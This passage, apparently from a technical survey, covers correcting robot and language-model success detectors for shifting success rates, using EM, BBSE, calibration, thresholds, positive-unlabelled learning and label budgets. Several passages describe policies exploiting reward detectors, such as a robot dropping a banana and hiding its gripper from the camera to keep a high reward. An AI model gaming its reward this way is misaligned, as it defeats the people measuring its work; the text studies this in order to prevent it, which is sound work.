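Σ log [ sᵢ · q / p_S + (1 − sᵢ) · (1 − q) / (1 − p_S) ]

where sᵢ is the score of episode i. Saerens and colleagues warned that the procedure might stop at a local maximum. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, later proved that the function is concave, so EM can't get stuck at a wrong one.

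Four episodes are far too few for a useful estimate, since the standard error is about 0.38, as large as the estimate. The likelihood can also be used to test whether the success rate has changed. If it has not, twice the gain in log-likelihood from using the estimate instead of the source success rate approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, so a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The four scores give 0.1, while 400 episodes with the same mix of scores would give 9.6.

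### Calibrated scores

EM treats scores as probabilities, so they have to be calibrated. For example, 80% of the source episodes with a score of 0.8 should be real successes. BBSE doesn't require calibrated scores.

Miscalibrated scores bias EM's estimate of the success rate. In balanced data, 90% of the episodes that the running example's detector accepts are successes, as are 10% of those it rejects. If the detector scores every accepted episode 0.9 and every rejected episode 0.1, EM finds the right success rate in a large batch. If the detector is overconfident and the scores are 0.99 and 0.01, EM in effect uses error rates of 1% and estimates 13% when the true rate is 5%, and 83% when it is 90%. These estimates are hardly better than the raw acceptance rate. Underconfident scores of 0.8 and 0.2 cause the opposite error, and EM estimates 0% and 100% for the same two true rates.

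Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, showed that the error for a two-score classifier of this kind is proportional to the miscalibration and to the distance between the source and target success rates. A poorly calibrated detector can therefore seem to work on a batch that resembles its training data and fail when the policy has changed most. For the general case, they proved a bound with two parts. One part shrinks with the square root of the number of unlabelled examples, while the other depends on the calibration error and isn't reduced by more episodes.

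Engineers can calibrate a finished detector on held-out labelled episodes. Platt scaling, the standard method for two classes, replaces each score's log-odds by

A · (log-odds) + B

with A and B chosen to make the true labels as likely as possible. A corrects overconfidence or excessive caution, and B corrects a detector that is too generous or too harsh overall. Temperature scaling, a popular method for neural networks, fits only A. Alexandari and colleagues found that it often left a systematic bias in the average score and that EM needed the B term as well.

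They also recommend setting p_S to the detector's average calibrated score on the held-out source data, instead of the fraction of episodes labeled as successes. If half of those episodes succeeded but their scores average 0.55, EM with a p_S of 0.50 will estimate a shift even on a new batch from the same source.

The prior correction and B both add a constant to the log-odds. If a team fits B on fresh labels from the current policy, B already includes the change in the success rate, so applying the prior correction afterwards would count that change twice.

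### EM compared with BBSE

Saerens and colleagues compared EM with the confusion-matrix method, which BBSE later revived. They trained a small neural network on a balanced set of artificial data with two classes and applied it to sets of 1,000 cases. When the true share of one class was 10%, EM gave an estimate of 14.7% and the confusion-matrix method gave 18.1%. Correcting the outputs with EM's estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% that the true share would have given. When the share had not changed, the correction lowered accuracy by 0.1 points.

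That comparison put the confusion-matrix method at a disadvantage, because the team measured the matrix on the network's own training data, where a network makes unusually few errors. The published accuracies imply that the uncorrected network assigned about 18% of cases to the class that made up 10% of them, so the confusion matrix had corrected almost none of the error.

Alexandari and colleagues measured it on held-out data, and the result depended on calibration. The table shows the median squared error of the estimated class weights under severe shifts on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 8,000 labelled and 8,000 unlabelled images. BBSE here uses average scores instead of verdicts.

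| Calibration | EM | BBSE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0080 | 0.0009 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.0069 | 0.0009 |
| Temperature scaling with bias terms | 0.0002 | 0.0010 |

With two classes, the method in the last row is Platt scaling. The calibrated methods performed almost equally under mild shifts. On photographs of retinas graded for diabetic eye disease, the team reduced the share of healthy eyes from 73% to 50%. Correcting the predictions then raised accuracy by 2.2 points without calibration and by 4.6 points with calibration that included the bias terms.

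Garg and colleagues found that calibrated EM had a squared error 2 to 10 times lower than BBSE's, depending on the size of the shift. When they limited EM to the information in the confusion matrix, its advantage disappeared. BBSE is less accurate because it uses only the detector's verdicts, and scores of 0.51 and 0.99 produce the same verdict.

EM's gain over BBSE may be smaller for a success detector, which has only two classes. The invented scores of the detector in the running example fall into four ranges. If engineers knew exactly how successes and failures are distributed over these ranges, EM's standard errors on 400 episodes would be 1.8, 2.9 and 2.1 percentage points at the three stages of training, compared with 2.2, 3.0 and 2.4 for BBSE.

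Recent tests mostly support the need for calibration. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, compared EM with regularised BBSE on CIFAR-10. Under extreme shifts and without calibration, EM's squared error was about four times that of BBSE when both had 4,000 labelled images. With bias-corrected temperature scaling, the two tied at that size, and EM was ahead with 1,000 or 2,500 images. Their own method, which did better still with that calibration, counts the most confident verdicts first, then corrects the remaining scores one by one to the class shares found so far. A weakness of this whole family is that different calibration methods can give different answers. *ELSA* (2023) proposes an estimator intended to avoid having to choose one.

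The test closest to a language-model judge comes from Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*. They studied Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a list of options. Such a model has no known source success rate for a new task, so they substituted its average prediction on unlabelled development examples. On a hate-speech task, EM reduced Jev's average calibration error under shift only from 0.271 to 0.254. Calibrating on labelled examples before applying EM reduced it to 0.071, because most of the error was unrelated to the shift. EM increased the calibration error when they used the true class shares as the source instead of the average prediction, which agrees with Alexandari and colleagues' advice.

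Jev also gave the correct option a probability of exactly zero in 0.4% to 7% of cases, depending on the task. Odds of zero stay zero when multiplied by any factor, so neither EM nor the prior correction can change such a score. A team whose judge returns rounded probabilities should ask for more decimal places or keep the scores slightly away from 0 and 1.

### Effects on three kinds of reward

Correcting the scores makes them better probabilities, but the effect on training depends on how the team turns them into rewards.

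If the reward is the log-odds of success, the correction adds the same constant to every episode's reward. For a detector trained on balanced data, the constant is −2.9 at a success rate of 5% and +2.2 at 90%. It has no effect on GRPO, which subtracts the average reward. But if a robot receives the reward at every time step, a constant of −2.9 per step penalises long episodes, and the policy may learn to end them early.

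If the reward is the log-probability, as in SERL, the correction changes some rewards much more than others.

| Detector's score | Reward without correction | Corrected to 5% success | Corrected to 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.01 | −0.18 | −0.001 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | −1.14 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −3.00 | −0.11 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | −5.15 | −0.69 |

The adjustment keeps the episodes in the same order but changes the gaps between their rewards. The gap between episodes scored 0.99 and 0.9 grows tenfold early in training, so the policy then gains much more from turning a likely success into a near-certain one. Late in training, that gap almost vanishes. Most rewards are then close to zero, and the remaining differences are mostly between clear failures and all other episodes.

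If the reward is 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, correcting the scores is equivalent to moving the threshold. TPR and FPR both rise as the threshold falls.

### A threshold that follows the success rate

The best argument for moving the threshold is that it reduces errors now. In balanced data, the success rates in the running detector's four score ranges are 3%, 21%, 79% and 97%, from the lowest range to the highest. Suppose the threshold can be 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and the team considers both kinds of error equally bad.

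| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 5% | 30% | 90% |
| Threshold with the fewest errors | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| TPR and FPR at that threshold | 0.60 and 0.02 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.98 and 0.40 |
| Errors with that threshold | 3.9% | 10% | 5.8% |
| Errors with a fixed threshold of 0.5 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Acceptance rate with the moving threshold | 4.9% | 34% | 92% |
| Acceptance rate with the fixed threshold | 14% | 34% | 82% |

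Early in training, the moving threshold cuts errors by more than half. It also raises precision from 32% to 61%, which matters to a team that trains only on accepted episodes.

Fewer errors do not always speed up learning. J falls from 0.80 to 0.58 both early and late, which weakens the average signal if the advantages only subtract the mean. A higher learning rate could make up for that. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, and the resulting gap, J/σ, grows by about 17% early and 4% late, so the moving threshold is a modest improvement for GRPO at best.

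When successes are rare, the threshold with the fewest errors may reject most of them. Here it discards 40% of real successes at a success rate of 5%. If the team requires an actual success probability of 0.85, the detector accepts nothing at this success rate, because even its highest scores mean only a 61% chance of success, and the policy would receive no reward to learn from. *Incremental Robot Learning of New Objects with Fixed Update Time* (Camoriano, Pasquale and colleagues, 2016) addresses the same problem in object recognition. A classifier that minimises errors rarely predicts an object the robot has only just begun to see, so the paper weights the classes to keep the decision rule from depending on how common each object is. Zhang and colleagues observed the same trade-off when they corrected image classifiers for extreme new class shares. Accuracy rose slightly, but average recall,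 the share of each class that the classifier recognises, fell by a significant margin.

A fixed threshold also keeps rewards comparable. With the moving threshold, the best setting changes from 0.75 to 0.5 when the success rate passes 21%. This change raises the mean reward from 14% to 27%, although the policy has not improved. To estimate the success rate from verdicts, the team would also need to measure TPR and FPR at every threshold it uses. Algorithms that reuse stored episodes would mix rewards given under different thresholds, unless the team saves the raw scores and recalculates the rewards after each change.

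Saerens and colleagues mention an older alternative, the minimax rule, which sets the threshold for the least favourable success rate and so needs no estimate of the current one. If both types of error are equally bad, the rule picks the threshold where their rates are equal. For the running detector, that threshold is 0.5, and the overall error rate there never exceeds 10%, whatever the success rate.

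A fixed threshold may be good enough for smaller changes in the success rate. Iqbal and colleagues set a confidence threshold on unshifted data and applied it under 200 random shifts of moderate size. On average, the error rate among answers that passed the threshold rose from 20.5% to 20.9% on a financial task and from 3.1% to 3.9% on a question-classification task. But an average over shifts in many directions can hide a large effect in one of them, and a policy's success rate moves mostly in one direction as it learns.

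### Feedback from acceptance to leniency

A moving threshold becomes dangerous when it is based on the detector's own predictions. An example is a weaker detector with four possible scores, trained on balanced data and perfectly calibrated.

| Score | Share of successes | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 40% |

The team accepts an episode if its corrected probability of success exceeds one half. When the source data has equal numbers of successes and failures, the raw score must therefore exceed one minus the assumed success rate. After each batch, the team uses the latest acceptance rate as the new assumed success rate. The policy succeeds 78% of the time and does not change.

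In the first batch, the assumed success rate is 50% and the threshold is 0.50, so the detector accepts scores of 0.8 and 0.6, which make up 61% of episodes. That rate lowers the threshold to 0.39, so scores of 0.4 also pass and the acceptance rate rises to 83%. The threshold then drops to 0.17, and the detector accepts every episode. An acceptance rate of 100% sets the threshold to zero, so the detector keeps accepting every episode. All episodes then earn the same reward, and the policy stops learning. If the policy succeeded 22% of the time, the same rule would lower the acceptance rate from 39% to 17% and then to zero.

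Estimating the success rate independently of the current threshold avoids this problem. EM works from the raw scores, and BBSE can use a fixed reference threshold. For the first batch, BBSE gives (0.61 − 0.30) / 0.40, or 78%. The threshold moves once, to 0.22, and stays there.

This adjustment assumes label shift. When a policy learns to exploit the detector, both estimates are too high, and the threshold falls when it should rise. In the earlier calculation where training made accepted episodes ten times as likely, the true success rate was 67%, but the best fit to the scores gave 88%. A threshold based on this estimate would drop from 0.5 to 0.25 and accept another 6% of episodes. The prior correction would give those episodes a 66% chance of being successes, when their actual success rate would be 10%.

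A sensible rule is to tighten the detector's threshold using an automatic estimate, but to loosen it only after people have labelled a sample of current episodes. A threshold that is too loose is harder to notice because it produces a rising reward curve that looks like progress, while one that is too strict can slow or stop learning but shows up as a low acceptance rate.

### One success rate per task or one for the whole batch

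The correction is right only for a group of episodes that share a success rate. Suppose one detector judges both RoboCat's apple lifts, which succeed 57% of the time, and its strawberry lifts, which succeed 8% of the time. The detector was trained on balanced data for each fruit and gives one lift of each a score of 0.85. Correcting with each fruit's own success rate gives 0.88 for the apple lift and 0.33 for the strawberry lift. With equal numbers of each, the combined success rate is 32.5%, and correcting with that rate would give 0.73 for both.

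The source success rate must also be specific to the task, because a detector that can recognise the task may already have learned that some tasks usually succeed and others usually fail. Suppose 50% of the detector's training episodes succeeded overall, but 90% did on an easy task, and the policy still succeeds 90% of the time on that task. No correction is needed, but a team that used the overall source rate of 50% would multiply the odds by 9 and raise a correct probability of 0.90 to 0.99.

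Using a separate success rate for each task makes the probabilities more accurate, but it is harder to justify for rewards. With a separate threshold for each task, a doubtful apple lift would earn a reward when an equally convincing strawberry lift would not. The detector would be strictest on the hard task, where the policy most needs rewards. If the team also uses the detector to choose which tasks to practise, as the RoboCat team did, this could hide the policy's progress on the strawberry. Separate success rates are more useful for reporting results and for choosing which accepted episodes are safe to imitate.

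They are also difficult to estimate. With eight responses to one prompt, the running detector's estimate for that prompt has a standard error of about 21 percentage points at a success rate of 30%. Grouping prompts by difficulty gives steadier estimates. Adding pseudo-counts, which are imaginary episodes at an expected success rate, also limits how far a few real episodes can move the estimate. With 20 imaginary episodes at 30%, eight real ones whose corrected scores average 0.60 would raise the estimate only to 39%. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) builds pseudo-counts into each round of EM and adjusts them as the estimate changes.

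## Retraining the detector on the policy's own episodes

A new threshold can't help a detector that gives a new kind of failure the same scores as real successes. The team then has to retrain the detector, and the obvious data to use is the policy's own episodes, which usually have no labels. The team can leave these episodes out and reuse its old labels, assume that they all failed, treat them as a mixture of successes and failures, or pay someone to label a few. A rising success rate affects each choice differently.

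### Reweighting old labels

The cheapest method uses only the labelled data the team already has. Lipton and colleagues use the importance weights from BBSE to train a new classifier that minimises

Σ w(yᵢ) · loss(xᵢ, yᵢ)

so that each example counts in proportion to the weight of its class. If the confusion matrix is too close to having no inverse, the algorithm sets every weight to 1, which amounts to ordinary training. For the running example, whose source data are balanced, successes get a weight of 0.1 and failures 1.9 when the policy succeeds 5% of the time. At 90% success the weights are 1.8 and 0.2.

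With unlimited data and a flexible model, retraining with class weights gives the same scores as the prior correction. The weights turn the source shares of successes and failures into the target shares, so the best score for each record is its probability of success at the new rate. Retraining has an advantage mainly when the model is too simple to fit all the data. Such a model must make some mistakes, and the weights shift them to the class that has become rare.

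Lipton and colleagues tested the method on the CIFAR-10 photographs with a small neural network. They varied the share of one class from 0% to 100% in steps, or drew all ten shares at random, and compared weighted with unweighted training. They report that weighting improved the predictions. But they trained the network for only 10 epochs, or passes through the data, and Lipton later found that the number of epochs matters a great deal.

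Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, they no longer had a clear effect. The same happened when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases, but it took over 100 epochs, whereas people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four.

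The likely cause is that a large network can classify every training example correctly. Once it does, training keeps lowering the loss by making the scores more extreme, and the examples nearest the boundary come to dominate. For linear models, earlier theory shows that the boundary settles where the margin between the classes is widest, which depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal account of the effect. Weights can still matter when training stops after a limited number of steps, according to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024).

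Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large network parameters, restored part of the class weights' effect, while dropout, another common regulariser, did not. This remedy is awkward because the strength of an unrelated penalty then determines how much the class weights count. Discarding examples from one class worked better, but it can lose a lot of data. To imitate a 90% success rate with 500 labelled successes and 500 failures, a team would keep all the successes and only 56 failures.

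For a success detector, it is usually simpler to train without weights, calibrate on held-out data and then apply the prior correction. Longer training can't undo the correction because it is applied afterward. Neither weighting nor the correction gives the detector examples of failures that are missing from the old data.

### Treating every policy episode as a failure

*VICE* avoids the need for labelled failures. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, ask the user only for examples of the desired outcome, such as images of a finished task. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

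1. Run the policy and record the states it visits.
2. Train a classifier to separate the user's examples from the policy's states.
3. Update the policy with a reward derived from the classifier.

If the policy finds a way to fool the classifier, the states it reaches become training examples of failure in the next round, which is an advantage over a fixed detector. But the algorithm also labels the policy's successes as failures, and these mislabeled successes become more common as the policy improves.

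The effect on the scores is easy to derive for a plain classifier trained on equal numbers of success examples and policy episodes. Assume that no record could come from both a success and a failure, and that the policy's successes look like the user's examples. Let g(x) be the probability of record x among successes. The record then has probability g(x) among the examples and p · g(x) among the policy's episodes, where p is the success rate. The best possible score for a real success is therefore

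g(x) / [g(x) + p · g(x)] = 1 / (1 + p)

The classifier's score for a success is 0.95 when the policy succeeds 5% of the time, 0.67 at 50% and 0.53 at 90%. With PAKT's threshold of 0.85, no success would earn a reward once the success rate passed 18%. The score falls further if the classifier is trained on more policy episodes than examples. With five policy episodes per example, it is 0.29 at a success rate of 50%.

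In this ideal case the shrinkage does no lasting harm. Failures still score 0, and a team that knows p can recover the true probability of success as p · score / (1 − score). (*VICE* itself uses a classifier with a special form that includes the probability of the policy's action, and takes only the learned part as the reward, so the formula doesn't describe its rewards directly.)

Real classifiers train on limited data, which makes the problem worse. When most of the policy's episodes succeed, the outcome no longer separates them from the user's examples. The classifier can then lower its loss only by using irrelevant differences, such as the lighting in the example photographs. As a result, the policy loses reward for successes that differ from the examples in ways that don't matter.

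Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured the harm caused by mislabelled successes. They used GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which trains a classifier to tell the policy's episodes from expert demonstrations and rewards the policy for resembling the expert. Their tasks came from BabyAI, a simulated grid world in which an agent follows written instructions. To isolate the effect of the mislabelling, they used the simulator's true outcomes to remove successful policy episodes from the classifier's training data. The policy never received those outcomes as a reward.

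The table gives the policies' final success rates with the smallest sets of demonstrations, roughly 2,000 to 5,500 per task.

| Task | All policy episodes count as failures | Real successes removed | Mismatched instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to a named object | 52.3% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| Pick up an object described by its location | 60.4% | 98.2% | 96.5% |
| Put one object next to another | 26.9% | 66.7% | 98.2% |

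With 64 times as many demonstrations, removing the successes improved the results by only 1.0 to 2.5 percentage points. Mislabelled successes therefore do the most harm when there are few success examples, which is normal in robotics. A set of 200 images is easier to memorise than one of 100,000 demonstrations.

The last column shows a remedy that needs no true outcomes. Żołna and colleagues paired each policy episode with a randomly chosen wrong instruction. For example, an episode of fetching a yellow key is almost certainly a failure at fetching a red ball, however good the policy is. They combined this with a second classifier that learned to tell finished demonstrations from unfinished ones. Without the second classifier, the success rates were about 90%.

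A team could do the same with a language model by pairing each response with a different prompt. But a judge trained on such pairs would learn little about subtle mistakes, because a proof about triangles is obviously not an answer to a question about prime numbers. Żołna and colleagues describe a similar weakness in their own method, where the classifier may recognise a wrong instruction from the first image alone.

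### Treating policy episodes as unlabelled

Positive-unlabelled learning trains a classifier from labelled examples of one class and an unlabelled mixture of both classes. Here the labelled examples are known successes and the mixture is the policy's recent episodes. The method estimates the loss on failures without any labelled failures.

If a share p of the policy's episodes succeeded, the average loss from calling every episode a failure is

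loss on policy episodes = p · (loss on successes) + (1 − p) · (loss on failures)

The success examples provide an estimate of the first term on the right. Subtracting it leaves the part due to failures. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, therefore minimise

q · L⁺(examples) + max{ 0, L⁻(policy) − q · L⁻(examples) }

Here q is the assumed success rate, L⁺ is the average loss from calling a group successes, and L⁻ is the average loss from calling it failures. The true loss on failures can't be negative, but a flexible network can push the estimated difference below zero by memorising the success examples. The maximum removes the benefit of doing so. Kiryo and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled digits. The loss on new images eventually rose without the maximum, but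 with it the classifier did better than one trained on 100 labelled even digits and 50 labelled odd ones.

This approach suits a learning policy because it needs only half of the label shift assumption. The policy's successes must look like the success examples, but its failures can change freely, since the classifier learns about them from current episodes. But the method requires the current success rate, which Kiryo and colleagues assume is known.

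#### A stale success rate

Suppose the team sets q once and the policy then improves. If q is below the true success rate and the classifier uses the usual logarithmic loss, the best score for a record is

score = (q / p) · (true probability of success)

If q is still 5% when the policy succeeds half the time, even an unmistakable success scores only 0.10. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector rejects every success once the policy's success rate p is more than twice q.

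A value of q that is too high causes the opposite problem. If q is 50% but the true success rate is 5%, a detector that accepts every success has an estimated loss of zero unless it also accepts more than 47% of failures, counting each mistake as a loss of 1. Training therefore does not favor a correct detector over one that accepts nearly half of the failures.

The formula also implies that the average score over the policy's episodes equals q whenever q is too low. A team that sets q to 50% and sees an average score of 0.50 therefore learns nothing about the policy from that average. The team has to estimate the success rate another way, preferably with an audit using fresh labels if the failures have changed.

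#### Experiments with a fixed value

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, applied the method to policy training. They noted that q should rise as the policy improves, but they kept it constant and left varying it to future work. On a simulated task in which a robot arm lifts a toy banana, low values of q made the detector classify every episode as a failure, and high values made it classify every episode as a success. A value of 0.5 gave the best detector and the best policy.

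They also compared the detector with ordinary GAIL on the lifting task. During training, GAIL's classifier kept accepting the demonstrations it had trained on but increasingly rejected new ones, which is the memorisation described above. The positive-unlabelled detector continued to accept both. It also did better on the harder task of stacking one cube on another, although the policy did not reach the best possible performance.

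Xu and Denil used the same idea to protect an existing reward model. They trained a second classifier to recognise states similar to the reward model's training data, and set the reward to zero in all other states. Without this classifier, the lifting policy learned to drop the banana and move its gripper out of the camera's view, where the reward model still predicted a high reward.

ORIL, a later system from DeepMind and Google Brain, learns from stored episodes instead of running the policy during training. In *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) set q to 0.5 throughout, although only about 25% of the episodes in their robot data succeeded. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the reward model classifies single states and successful episodes contain many unsuccessful states. ORIL still worked reasonably well.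 On a sliding task, the policy scored 214 with positive-unlabelled learning, 173 when the reward model treated unlabelled states as failures, and 312 when trained on true rewards. On stacking, the corresponding scores were 257, 232 and 300.

Żołna and colleagues also ran a test that comes close to changing the success rate while q stays fixed. They doubled the size of four other data sets by adding episodes from poor policies, which lowered the share of good episodes. ORIL's score rose by 10% on one task and 1% on another, but fell by 13% and 27% on the other two, so a wrong value of q doesn't always lower the score. The test doesn't show how much of the loss came from the reward model, since the policy also trained on the added episodes. It also doesn't cover the rise in the share of successes that occurs as a policy learns.

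Ranking policies is less sensitive to the success rate of the data. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (Irpan, Rao and colleagues, 2019) used positive-unlabelled learning to compare robot grasping policies on stored episodes, without running the policies. Each policy chose actions by a learned estimate of their value, and the method checked whether these estimates were higher for actions from successful episodes than for actions in general. A positive is an action that leaves success possible, and the paper argues for setting the share of positives to 1. If the share is set below the success rate of the stored data, the thresholded version of the method can give every policy a score of zero.

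Irpan and colleagues then changed the stored data. The scores still tracked real grasping performance when 28% or 51% of the stored episodes had succeeded, though slightly less well at 28%. In simulation, the rank correlation was 0.88 to 0.94 even when only 1% had succeeded. This is encouraging for choosing between finished policies, but a reward must also be accurate on individual episodes.

*Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) extends the non-negative loss to data in which one class is rare and some unlabelled positives are hard to tell from negatives. Both conditions apply to episodes from a policy that has just begun to succeed.

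### Buying labels

People can also label some of the policy's episodes. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, showed that a few dozen labels can be enough if the system chooses them well. At regular intervals, their robot showed the user the state with the highest predicted probability of success since the last query and asked whether the task was complete. They also tried asking about the states on which the classifier was least certain, but this worked less well. The false positives that a policy exploits have high scores, so asking about the highest-scoring states is more likely to find them.

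The experiments covered three real tasks, with 80 success images per task and 25 to 75 queries per run. The table gives success rates over 10 trials.

| Task | Fixed classifier | Queries only | *VICE* only | *VICE* with queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

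Ten trials per cell are too few to distinguish 60% from 100% with much confidence, but the fixed classifier clearly failed on all three tasks. In the combined method, a "yes" adds a success example, while a "no" changes nothing because the state already counts as a failure. The method takes its failures from all the robot's stored experience, so early failures dilute the successes mislabelled as failures. If the success rate had climbed steadily from 0% to 90%, 45% of the stored episodes would be successes, and a plain classifier would give a real success a score of 0.69 instead of the 0.53 it would give if 90% were successes.

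Querying the state with the highest score becomes less useful as the policy improves. In the running example, 68% of accepted episodes are failures early in training but only 1% are late in training, so nearly every late query would return a "yes". The successes that the detector wrongly rejects have low scores, so they are never queried. The answers also can't be used to estimate the success rate, because the queried states are not a random sample.

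#### Label budgets for the rarer class

Labeling episodes at random avoids that bias but yields few examples of the rarer class. If the policy succeeds 5% of the time, a team that wants 50 successes must label 50 / 0.05 = 1,000 episodes on average, and about 1,240 to be 95% sure of finding them. Collecting 50 failures at a 95% success rate takes the same number of labels. With 50 examples, an estimated error rate of 10% still has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

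The detector can reduce the number of labels needed. A team would label only accepted episodes when looking for successes and only rejected ones when looking for failures. The table shows the average number of labels for the detector in the running example.

| Success rate | Rarer class | Random labels for 50 examples | Labels chosen by the detector's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Successes | 1,000 | 156 |
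| 30% | Successes | 167 | 63 |
| 90% | Failures | 500 | 100 |
| 95% | Failures | 1,000 | 156 |

Labeling only episodes with the verdict that contains more of the rare class leaves out the detector's mistakes on that class, which are the most useful examples for retraining. At a success rate of 5%, only one in 172 rejected episodes is a real success. A reasonable compromise is to take most labels from the verdict with more of the rare class and the rest from a random sample of episodes, which can also be used to audit the detector.

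Teams can save money by labeling and storing failures early in training, when they are common. Later, teams can produce more failures by running an old copy of the policy or by having an operator stage near misses, as in PAKT. These failures may differ from the ones the current policy produces, so they can't fully replace labels on current episodes.

The old TPR and FPR no longer apply after any retraining, so the team has to measure them again on held-out labels and recalculate any stored rewards with the new detector. It should also keep the older failures in the training data, because a detector trained only on recent episodes may fail to detect mistakes that the policy could still make.

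### Frozen detectors in recent systems

VICE, GAIL and ORIL date from 2016 to 2020, and some newer systems avoid continuous retraining. PAKT keeps its robot detectors frozen during policy training, and Agnihotri and Kapoor do the same with their language-model judge. Moya and colleagues used their audit labels to correct the policy and left the checker unchanged. SERL, a robot-training package from 2024, still offers the older approach as an option.

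Freezing the detector keeps rewards comparable and keeps the policy's successes from being used as training examples of failure. A frozen detector can't learn about new exploits, so a sensible default is to audit it regularly and retrain it on labelled episodes when its error rates change. Positive-unlabelled learning is worth trying when labels are scarce but the team can still estimate the success rate.

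| Method | What the team needs to know | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the detector fixed | That TPR and FPR have not changed | The policy learns failures that the detector accepts |
| Reweight old labels by class | Current success rate; label shift must hold | The weights lose their effect in long training, and new failures stay unknown |
| Treat all policy episodes as failures | Examples of success | Scores of real successes fall towards 0.5 or lower as the policy improves |
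| Treat policy episodes as unlabelled | Examples that resemble the policy's successes; current success rate | A rate set too low rejects successes, and one set too high accepts failures |
| Label the highest-scoring episodes | True outcomes of a few dozen episodes | Late queries find few failures and miss wrongly rejected successes |
| Label random episodes | True outcomes of up to about 1,000 episodes | Small samples contain too few examples of the rarer class |

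## Why matching features across conditions costs accuracy

Sometimes a team needs a detector for one set of conditions but has labels from another, such as a simulator, a different laboratory or an early version of the policy. Reweighting the old labels can't correct for a large difference between conditions, because a simulated success doesn't look like a real one. A popular alternative is marginal feature alignment, which trains the detector on features that have the same overall distribution in both conditions. This can work very well when the success rates are equal, but when they differ, exact matching forces the detector to make mistakes.

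### Domain-adversarial training

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, introduced the best-known method, usually called DANN. The network has three parts:

- The encoder turns the record of an episode into a list of numbers, its features.
- The label classifier predicts from the features whether the episode succeeded.
- The domain classifier predicts from the same features whether the episode came from the source or the target.

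The label classifier learns from labelled source episodes. The domain classifier learns from both sets and needs no success labels, because the team knows where each episode came from. The encoder is trained to minimise

label loss on the source − λ · (domain loss on source and target)

The minus sign means that the encoder's objective improves when the domain classifier does worse. The features therefore keep information about success in the source and lose information about which domain an episode came from, and λ sets the balance between the two. Ganin and colleagues implement this with a "gradient reversal layer" between the encoder and the domain classifier. The layer passes the features forward unchanged and flips the sign of the gradient on the way back, so standard software can train the model.

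In the simplest test of DANN, the two classes were interlocking crescents of points, and the target was the same pattern rotated by 35 degrees. DANN classified every point correctly in both conditions, while an ordinary network made mistakes on the target. The two crescents had equal numbers of points in both conditions, so the class shares did not change.

The justification for DANN is an error bound by Shai Ben-David and co-authors. Without the terms for limited data, it is:

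target error ≤ source error + divergence + β

The divergence is twice the largest difference in any considered classifier's acceptance rate between the two conditions. β is the lowest total of source and target error that any one of those classifiers can reach. A team can estimate the first two terms without target labels, and DANN reduces both.

β may not be small, even if a person could judge both simulated and real episodes, because it depends on what a classifier can do with the features, and the encoder changes those features during training. Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, point out that reducing the first two terms can increase β, and is certain to when the class shares differ.

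### The smallest possible error

If the features match exactly, the detector accepts the same share of episodes in both conditions, because its verdict depends only on the features. Call this share a. In each condition, the error rate is at least the gap between a and the true success rate. For instance, a detector that accepts 50% of episodes when 90% succeed must wrongly reject at least 40% of all episodes. With success rates p_S in the source and p_T in the target:

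source error + target error ≥ |a − p_S| + |a − p_T| ≥ |p_T − p_S|

If the success rate is 50% in the source and 90% in the target, and the feature distributions match exactly, the detector's error rates on the two must add up to at least 40%. Successes make up a smaller share of the source than of the target, so some target successes must have the same features as source failures. If the detector makes no errors on the source, its error rate on the target is therefore at least 40%. Wu and colleagues state the general result in Proposition 3.1, which says that when the source error and the distance between the feature distributions are both zero, the target error is at least the difference in class shares.

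The table shows the best possible result at the three stages of policy training, assuming the source data are balanced, the detector is perfect on them, and the team matches the features again at each stage.

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 5% | 30% | 90% |
| Acceptance rate with matched features | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Lowest possible error with matched features | 45% | 20% | 40% |
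| Highest possible precision | 10% | 60% | 100% |
| Error of the running detector without matching | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A detector with matched features can be perfect on the source and still do much worse on the policy's episodes than the running detector.

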